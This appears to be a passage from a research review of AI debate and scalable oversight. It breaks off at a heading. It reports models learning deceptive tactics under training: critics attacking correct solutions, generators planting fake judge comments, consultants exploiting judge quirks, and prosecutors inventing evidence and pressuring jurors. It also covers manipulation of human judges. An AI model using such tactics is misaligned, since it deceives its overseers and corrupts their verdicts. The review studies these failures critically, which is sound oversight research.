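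KL divergence roughly measures how far each method shifts a model's arguments. Best-of-16 shifts them by at most 1.8 nats each. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them only for answers that a fixed language-model judge accepted as correct. In one pairing of model and judge, the model had shifted by 5.0 to 7.3 nats by the time the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. In another pairing, with a better judge, the shift was 13.5 to 15.8 nats. Best-of-N would need roughly 400 to 4,000 drafts to produce the smaller shift and 2 million to 20 million to produce the larger one. Not all of this shift makes a model more convincing, since training also changed details such as the layout of the answers.

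### What improved in the Claude 2 experiment

In 2023 a team at Anthropic used 1,586 QuALITY questions to train debaters based on Claude 2. The judge, also based on Claude 2, could not read the stories the questions were about. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The winner's reward was how strongly the judge preferred its answer, measured in log-odds, and the loser's penalty was the same amount.

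The debaters' Elo ratings rose over 50 training steps, and best-of-N selection raised them further. Bowman put the gain at 100 points, which predicts a 64% win rate against an unimproved version. He also reported in his slides that judge accuracy had risen from 73% to 78%, and concluded that the system had become better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. But Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) wrote in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the same work had failed to show a significant increase in accuracy.

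The two accounts differ because the Anthropic team trained the judge as well as the debaters. It showed the judge debates together with the correct answers, then tested three versions of the judge on 500 new questions. The first was right 73.1% of the time, and accuracy rose to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. Each figure is an average over the same range of debaters, from the least trained to the most, so the rise reflects improvement in the judge. When the team kept the judge fixed and compared weak debaters with strong ones, it found no strong effect on the judge's accuracy.

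Bowman's figures are therefore correct, but they don't show that training the debaters helped. Arnesen and colleagues are right about that narrower question. The judge did learn something useful about assessing arguments, since a second judge that the team trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%.

The flat result for debaters is weak evidence of how well judges resist a trained liar, because the honest copy had the same training as the dishonest one. In debates between unequal opponents, judges' accuracy depended heavily on the difference in the debaters' ratings, so a well-trained liar facing a less persuasive honest debater could lower it substantially. The trained judge handled these mismatches noticeably better than the original judge.

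### Better debaters and repetitive consultants

Arnesen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained it to imitate the human debaters from Michael and colleagues' experiment and the GPT-4 debaters from Khan and colleagues' experiment. Then they trained one version to win two-turn debates against itself and another to win consultancies.

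The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model trained on people's verdicts. Standard GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained to persuade, so using it as the judge would have made consultancy too easy to beat. The trained judge gave more realistic probabilities.

The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer, averaged over the ways the debate could continue. Training then pushed the model towards the better speech, and pushed harder when the difference in reward was larger. With the settings for debate, and ignoring a small extra term, the probability of the better speech relative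 to the worse one should grow by a factor of

e^(14 × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. If one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the factor is about 16. If they leave the judge 90% and 40% confident, it is about 1,100. Real training rarely hits such targets exactly, but best-of-16 could never make an argument more than 16 times as likely.

The researchers ran two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. The second round used speeches from the model that the first round had produced, so it could build on tactics the model had already learned. The researchers also tried rewarding debaters with the logarithm of the judge's confidence in their side. Like the similar scores in the human experiments, this reward heavily penalises a debater when that confidence is very low. The debater trained this way lost 59% of its matches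 against the one trained on the confidence itself. This fits the suspicion that a logarithmic score makes debaters too cautious, although the researchers didn't test that explanation.

After training that did not reward it for being right, the debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time in matches where each defended both answers. When each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained version than with the starting one, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

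Better rebuttals don't seem to explain the gain. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave a single speech, with no chance to reply. When the judge instead read speeches from two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate and 68% with one consultant. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from having arguments for both answers. The trained debater also quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version, which gave the judge more to compare. These results support debate as a source of evidence, but they don't show whether an honest debater can expose a trained liar.

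The consultant became more persuasive too, while the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. It convinced the judge in 36% of sessions before training on wins and in about 50% afterwards. If the judge accepts the consultant's answer half of the time and is right 68% of the time, it must believe an honest consultant in 68% of sessions and a dishonest one in 32%. The same calculation gives 54% and 18% before training. These figures are approximate because the 68% accuracy is an average over all stages of training. On this estimate, training nearly doubled the consultant's success rate when lying, and accuracy hardly moved only because its success rate when telling the truth rose by the same number of percentage points.

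A consultant that wins half its sessions is still a weak liar. The human consultants at New York University deceived people in 40% of their dishonest sessions. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. That judge was more gullible, so the consultants are hard to compare directly. But the flat trend can't continue forever, because accuracy must fall to 50% if the consultant always wins.

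Training also gave the consultant poor habits. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. It also used 70% fewer quotations than at the start, though this drop was barely statistically significant because the numbers varied so much. With no opponent to offer better evidence, the consultant had little to gain from finding more of its own.

Some of the consultant's persuasiveness worked only on the judge it had trained with. The researchers asked an ordinary GPT-4o model to judge the same agents at different stages of training. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters, so almost everything that convinced one judge also convinced the other, but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultant had apparently learned quirks of its own judge, a mild form of judge hacking. An experimenter who tested it with a new judge would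 find it a less persuasive liar than the training results suggested.

### Critics that attack correct solutions

Experiments in 2026 used mathematics instead of stories. As in the experiment by Arcadia Alignment, one copy of a model proposed a solution and another attacked it, so the critic was the dishonest agent whenever the solution was right. This time the critic also learned during training, because it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected.

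A small team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge in the main comparison was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Training lasted 100 steps, with 512 debates in each. The proposer's accuracy rose and ended above that of a lone proposer rewarded by the same weak judge, but below that of a proposer rewarded using the correct answers.

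Meanwhile, in the longer version of the protocol, where the critic spoke twice and had the last word, the judge's verdicts got sharply worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms as incomplete or short of a proof, whether or not anything was wrong with it. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then say the solution was wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern developed more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

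The proposals could improve even under a failing judge because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive three times as much reward on average as incorrect ones, so the proposer learns to solve the problem. Better answers from a debate-trained model therefore don't show that its judge can resist a dishonest critic. The results also come from a single training run of each kind, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the lone proposer.

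The team blamed the rules of the game for the baseless attacks. The rules gave the critic no reason to be honest about a correct solution and always let it speak last. Possible remedies include penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that an attack is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Either change might just lead the critic to find a subtler trick.

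Kenton and colleagues had a similar problem in preliminary experiments with Gemini models. With no length limit, the critic's attacks grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for going over. This largely stopped the critic from exploiting the judge, although at 150 words it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate.

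With these limits in place, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer than they did without a critic. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. It also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas accuracy without a critic declined. Because about three-quarters of the solutions were right at the peak, the critic was usually arguing for the wrong verdict. It often pointed to steps that the generator really had skipped. Otherwise it objected to ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers could be complex, but these objections rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

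Kenton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen experiment went differently partly because, when training began, the model could already solve most of the problems and assess the solutions. Such a critic has few real errors to find and may have little left to learn except persuasion. The Qwen critics could also write up to 768 tokens per turn, which gave them more room for rhetoric.

A word limit is a sensible way to keep training from going wrong, but it also weakens the dishonest agent. The result shows that this judge could withstand a trained critic limited to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues believe that, without some restriction of this kind, judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models. They also point out that the limit stops an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

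The quality of the judge mattered as much as the length of the attacks. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and wrote its accusations in capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply made the verdicts more reliable, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge. But the generator also began using capital letters and accusations in its replies.

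A critic that knows the truth may take longer to learn to convey it persuasively than to learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues separately trained a critic that had access to the correct answers. It learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right when that was its only job, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to sway from its initial assessment.

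### Persuaders with no opponent

The generator that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned a cruder method, which was to insert comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge also approved more solutions even as fewer were correct.

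An agent can reuse such tricks on many questions. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth of its original size, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

An older experiment seemed to show that ordinary training has the same effect on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small Llama 2 model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, using a reward model in place of human opinion. People then had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide whether each answer was right. In one version, they accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the model's training and 70.2% afterwards. In another, which used a different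 reward model, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model's own accuracy barely changed. On programming tasks, people's acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in that study's code. The training process cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, which removed information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no basis for rewarding correct answers over wrong ones. In a rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

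When Chandna and his co-authors fixed these problems for one of the reward models, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They had also switched to a newer Llama model and made other changes. When they kept those changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy hardly improved, but there was still no reward hacking, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other experiments. They accept that training on human feedback can encourage a model to mislead, but doubt that the original study shows how often this happens in ordinary training.

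The flaws matter differently for tests of oversight because they accidentally made the experiment resemble practice at dishonest consultancy, where a consultant assigned a wrong answer also can't win by being right. Wen and colleagues reported that the trained model learned to select misleading evidence, make up evidence and build consistent but false arguments. If the human results hold up, they suggest that a small model can learn to deceive hurried readers without being told to lie. But those readers had only three minutes and could not question the model, so their error rates don't predict how a practised consultancy judge would do.

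Wang avoided missing text by using short mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. The trained models had 0.5 billion or 1.5 billion parameters, and each produced about 10,000 to 16,000 graded answers during training. The table shows the results of training the smaller model against three judges from the same family, Qwen2.5. At the start, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it would approve 80% of correct answers.

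| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

With the weakest of these judges, the rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way to 100% after about 14 steps, or fewer than 1,000 graded answers. The better judges were fooled more slowly and, by the end, less often. Across the twelve pairings of model and judge, the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it would be fooled better than the gap in ability between the judge and the model did. But twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

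The wrong answers that fooled the judge often looked ordinary. In one, the model had to add up the 5, 8 and 28 drawings made by three people. It set out every step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge in the table accepted it. The training included no instruction to deceive, and this answer may be a mistake. Training favours such a mistake if the judge overlooks it, so a model with no skill at lying can fool a judge.

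A persuader that has to change somebody's mind learns more aggressive tactics. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty, and nobody argued for the defence. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved.

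In the harder version, the juror began with a 10% belief in guilt. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised this to about 59%. After 100 training steps, both the smaller and larger prosecutors raised it to about 96%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and directly pressured the juror to change its mind. They invented more claims in two settings where they had not trained, a house sale and a conversation about nutrition.

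Some of the claims that the prosecutors made up were not deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether each made-up claim was a true fact about the case. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the models became worse at recognising them. They made more errors when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Models generally argue better for what they believe, so training may strengthen a dishonest agent partly by making it less able to notice that it is wrong.

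Some of the defendants may have been guilty, so the rising persuasion score doesn't measure how often the juror reached the wrong verdict. It does show what a lone persuader learns when it isn't penalized for inventing evidence. Quotation checks like those on QuALITY would catch invented quotations but not misrepresented evidence, and misrepresentation was one of the tactics most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes, so the prosecutors could have become more persuasive without cheating, but their reward didn't favor doing so.

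Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable reduced cheating before training, but the effect faded once they began to earn rewards for persuasion. Training them to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at detection but barely changed how they argued. Penalizing each kind of unacceptable tactic worked better. After 200 steps with these penalties, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer such tactics than before training, while their persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. The penalties mostly reduced pressure on the juror and did less to stop the prosecutors from inventing or distorting evidence.

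## Do the results hold on other tasks and with newer models?

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but they measured this only on QuALITY, where the judge cannot read the story and depends on quotations from it. Six later studies used other tasks, newer models or different kinds of wrong answer. Those that compared more and less skilled debaters found a weaker link between debater skill and judge accuracy, or none.

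### Nine tasks and a weaker trend

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad replication in 2024. They turned nine datasets into two-option questions and sampled 128 questions from each. In three of the datasets, only the agents could read a source text, and software checked their quotations from it. Five of the other six had no source text and covered mathematics, logic, exam subjects, expert science and common misconceptions, and the sixth had questions with images. In all six, the judge saw everything the agents saw, so the agents' only advantage was running on a better model.

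In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for both answers. It wrote four versions of each debate speech, then picked the most persuasive in a separate call. Choosing from four drafts is mild selection. By the best-of-N formula, it shifts a model's arguments by at most 0.64 nats, about a third of the figure for 16 drafts.

The dishonest side was also at a disadvantage because, for multiple-choice questions, the researchers paired the right answer with a wrong option chosen at random. Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting wrong option.

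Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Results were mixed on text-only questions with no hidden text. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from reading a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. Much of debate's success on QuALITY may therefore come from giving the judge information it lacks.

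To test the link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, the researchers had five debaters write one opening argument each, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. Four were different models, and the fifth was Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection. All five had higher Elo ratings when they argued for right answers. On the tasks with a hidden text, accuracy rose with the debaters' overall rating, though less than Khan and colleagues had found. On the text tasks with no hidden text, the debaters' ratings were close together and accuracy varied little. The gap between debaters' ratings when arguing for right and wrong answers wasn't clearly wider for more skilled debaters.

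These debates had no rebuttals, so they couldn't show whether a better honest debater exposes a better liar. Most of the differences in skill also came from swapping one model for another. The two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 differed only in the use of best-of-N, which selects the best of several drafts. The extra drafts raised the Elo rating but didn't significantly raise accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is supposed to approximate training. The result is little evidence about resistance to better lies, since both sides had the same help.

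Engels and colleagues compared more models but did not try to make them more persuasive. They used general capability in place of persuasive skill, and measured it by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. On TruthfulQA, the judge's rating rose with general capability but the debaters' ratings did not. The same pattern appeared on QuALITY and on a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, which has questions about short passages, neither the debaters' nor the judge's general capability made much difference.

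However, a model can rise on a leaderboard based on ordinary conversations without learning to lie well, and Engels and colleagues suspected that the ratings partly reflect voters' tastes rather than intelligence. They also estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the overseen system were rated 400 points above its overseer. That estimate depends on the debaters they measured, and the true figure would be lower if a model trained to deceive performed better than its general capability predicts.

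### When the agent chooses the wrong answer itself

A model that argues for its own mistaken answer doesn't have to overcome any reluctance to lie. Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies and open debates, which reuse the assigned transcripts, include such cases.

When the agent chose the wrong answer, judges were much less accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. Consultancy judges accepted wrong choices about as readily as right ones. Debate judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also some right ones that a consultancy judge would have accepted. On tasks with a hidden text, overall accuracy was still higher in open consultancy, because Gemini chose correctly on 88% of those questions and a judge could do well by agreeing with it.

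In the earlier example, a consultancy judge who accepted 90% of these answers, whether right or wrong, had an accuracy of about 80%. A debate judge who accepted 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones would have an accuracy of only 76%. But an agent trained to win the consultancy judge's approval would gain nothing by being right. Debate would be much better for training, despite its lower accuracy, because a right answer would be 30 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one.

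When Gemini chose the wrong answer in an open debate, its opponent, a copy of the same model, had to defend the right answer that the model had rejected. If models argue better for answers they would choose themselves, this setup favours the wrong side and makes the judge's task harder. Judges still caught far more mistakes than they did in consultancy.

Consultancy judges also rejected fewer wrong answers when the model had chosen the answer itself than when it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues think this is because models make their own mistakes on harder questions. The model may also have argued for its own answers with more conviction, and sorting old transcripts can't separate the two explanations. Either way, accuracy against models assigned to argue for wrong answers overstated how well these judges would catch a model's own mistakes.

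### Honest mistakes and independent critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a form of debate in which neither side is assigned to lie. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can read the problem and the solution, so it can check the critic's objections. The tests covered 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles that require working out a rule that transforms coloured grids.

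In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1, and the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

The researchers attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B debated and the smaller gpt-oss-20B judged. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the criticism instead. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this explanation.

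In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. That is good when the critic is trying to be right, but it doesn't show whether the judge would resist a critic that deliberately approved bad solutions or invented flaws in good ones. When these critics were wrong, they had mostly failed to object to a bad solution. The critics rewarded for getting solutions rejected made the opposite mistake of attacking correct ones, so a judge that copes with the first kind of critic may not cope with the second.

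Later rebuttals added nothing to the critic's opening statement. This may be because neither side was trying to hide anything, so further questioning had little to expose.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also used natural mistakes. They asked pairs of models expert-level questions and kept 620 that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer to the end. The researchers propose an alternative in which the models look for the source of their disagreement and either may adopt the other's answer.

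The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, could read the questions but could rarely answer them. The table shows their average accuracy across the three datasets and both pairs.

| What the judge received | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Choosing at random between the models' two answers would have given 50%, so on average the debates did not help the judges choose. The judges did better when they read two sets of arguments written independently. Always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than even the collaborative method achieved.

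Jiang and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, a factor they took from Khan and colleagues, and found only limited improvements. They tested this on the collaborative method, in which both models try to find the right answer, so the test doesn't show what a more persuasive liar would do in a debate.

The researchers assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either protocol. Once the two models agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it would almost never catch the error if one model persuaded the other to give a false answer.

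### Claude Opus 4.5 before human and model judges

Carro and colleagues also assigned a debater to argue for false statements, but used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements, ten for each of ten scientific and technological topics. On supersonic aircraft, for example, one debater might say that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the other that it concerned only exploratory research. The model argued for both statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

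The researchers did not train the liar to persuade or use best-of-N selection to improve its arguments. It had to defend whichever falsehood they had written. Carro and colleagues point out that this tests average cases rather than the worst case, since a real deceiver could look for the false claims its judge is most likely to accept. The judges had no source text or verified quotations, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and on what each debater said about the other's claims.

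In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). In consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 507 participants were spread over five conditions, and the percentages imply that about 90 people judged the debates and about 80 the consultancies.

The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the p-value suggests. The debate judges started below 50%, so they would probably have improved just by guessing again. In a group of about 90, a final score of 57.6% could also come from guessing, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could be due to chance. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it as a group. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading and before the discussion, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When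 the researchers combined the two conditions, 61.3% of the verdicts after reading were correct, which is better evidence that the debates helped.

Language models showed no general gain. The table gives results for judges that the researchers had not instructed to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
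| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the larger commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, by five or six points. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data, so an honest debater could add little, while a dishonest one could talk them out of a correct answer. The debates hurt Gemma 3 4B, the smallest judge in the table, most. After reading them, it sided with the liar slightly more often than with the honest debater, although nobody had optimised the lies.

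The researchers also told some judges to adopt a true or false belief about the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 held the false belief, it was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards. With the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. The debates seemed to give it arguments for what it already believed. A lone consultant moved it away from its assigned belief, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with the false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% with the true one. Other models behaved differently, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 4% to 20% after a debate when it held the false belief. The judges had conflicting instructions to stay in character and to change their minds if the reasons were strong, so some of the differences may come from how each model handled the conflict.

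### Arguments designed to exploit human judges

A dishonest debater could also improve its chances by exploiting known weaknesses in human judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect who had looked guiltiest to readers of a mystery website. Judges read only the debate, not the story. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the culprit is Fiona, whose pointed heels dent the bedroom carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

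A language model wrote every speech from a plan that fixed the facts to include and the conclusion to draw. After producing a plain version of each debate, it rewrote one side's main argument and rebuttal in one of four manipulative styles:

- Anchoring presents one early accusation as the point of reference and keeps returning to it.
- Jargon describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Fallacies are errors of reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
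- Verbosity makes the case longer by adding another reason.

The researchers then showed each manipulated debate to six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and otherwise regenerated it. This resembles best-of-N selection with a panel of models in place of the preference model, except that a debate had to influence only one of the six to pass. The final set had 64 manipulated debates and four plain ones. Half of the manipulations helped the side accusing the culprit and half the side accusing the innocent suspect.

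The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus for finding the culprit. Manipulation moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for each style was positive, but none was statistically significant on its own. Verbosity had the largest estimate, at 11.1 points, but it also added real evidence from the story, so some judges may have responded reasonably to a better-supported case.

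In the control group, 72 people judged the plain debates, and only about half of them were right. Judges of the manipulated debates did equally well overall, because the manipulation helped the true side as often as the false one. If only the dishonest side had used it, accuracy would have been roughly nine points lower. The experiment shows that rhetoric can sway verdicts. It doesn't show that rhetoric can ruin a debate protocol that would otherwise have worked, because the control group did no better than guessing.

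The control group also chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. A difference in difficulty doesn't undermine the main result, because the researchers manipulated both sides equally often within each story.

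The results are less clear when the manipulated debates are compared with the control group. First speakers won 67% of debates when they used manipulation, slightly less than the 71% they won without it. Second speakers won 50% with manipulation and 29% without. The control group was small, so this difference between speakers may be noise. Even so, it means the size of the effect depends heavily on comparing the two manipulated groups with each other.

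Participants who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Participants as a whole were right only about half the time, and accuracy hardly varied with confidence, so high confidence was uninformative rather than a sign of error. In the study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, 74% of verdicts were correct among people who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer therefore can't assume that confident verdicts are more reliable without testing this on the task in question.

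Recognising manipulation might offer some protection. Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants said which side they thought was manipulative after giving their verdicts, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Its speeches were the same as in the plain debate, and the rebuttals replied to a fixed summary of the other side's case. A live opponent could have translated the jargon or pointed out a third explanation. But the manipulative debater was also restricted, because it could not invent facts, tailor its arguments to the judge or choose its own strategy. A debater trained to lie might do all three, which would give the honest debater more to answer.

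### Ordering the studies by the strength of the wrong side

The table orders the experiments roughly by how much the researchers did to help the wrong answer win. The persuasiveness of the arguments may not follow the same order, since a sincere mistake can be more convincing than a reluctant lie.

| Study | Who argued for the wrong answer | How the researchers strengthened it | What the judge could check | Result |
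|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | A model that had made a mistake | No strengthening | The problem and solution | Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings |
| Jiang and colleagues | A model that had made a mistake and could not concede | No strengthening in the main debates | The question | Debate did worse than separate arguments |
| Engels and colleagues | Models told which side to argue | More capable models | The question, and quotations on some tasks | More capable debaters made little difference |
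| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, assigned a false statement | A newer model, with no selection or persuasion training | Its own knowledge | People improved; most models did not |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini Pro 1.5, assigned a wrong answer | Best of four drafts | Quotations on three tasks, the full question on six | Selection did not significantly change accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | A model following a plan to accuse an innocent suspect | Manipulative styles, screened on six models | Only the debate | Verdicts moved towards the manipulative side |

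What debate gives the judge seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the wrong side, which doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Debate didn't help in Jiang and colleagues' study, where nobody was trying to deceive, but it did help people judge lies that Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned to tell. Judges gained most when debate gave them passages they couldn't otherwise read or objections they could check.

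None of the six studies trained a model to win when arguing for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues strengthened only one side, and verdicts moved towards it, but they had also prevented the other side from replying.

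## Could a dishonest debater win even against a capable honest one?

Researchers have also studied debate as a formal game, because a mathematical proof can cover every possible liar within stated limits, while an experiment can only test the liars they recruit, prompt or train. This work tests debate's premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

Irving and colleagues analysed debate under optimal play, where both debaters make the best possible move at every turn, taking every possible reply into account. The liar tells the most effective lie available, and the honest debater finds the flaw in it, however long the search takes. The debaters break the question into smaller ones and follow their disagreement down to a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can then reach correct verdicts on problems far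 too large for the judge to solve alone.

The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. A real honest debater has limited computing power, so it might be unable to find the flaw in its opponent's argument in time, even if the two are equally capable.

### Looking for ways to cheat

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Several of the debaters also helped analyse the protocol's weaknesses. When the team found a way for the dishonest side to win unfairly, they changed the rules to prevent it.

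At first, dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team then required both sides to make explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Debaters could also say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this in debates between AI systems, the researchers proposed saving a copy of the debater each time it made a statement. The opponent could question the copy, which wouldn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute. A liar would therefore have to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself.

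The scoring caused another problem. Suppose an honest debater says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers switched to a score that heavily penalises false certainty.

They had no such remedy for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few errors that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is wrong.

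### A proof with one bad step

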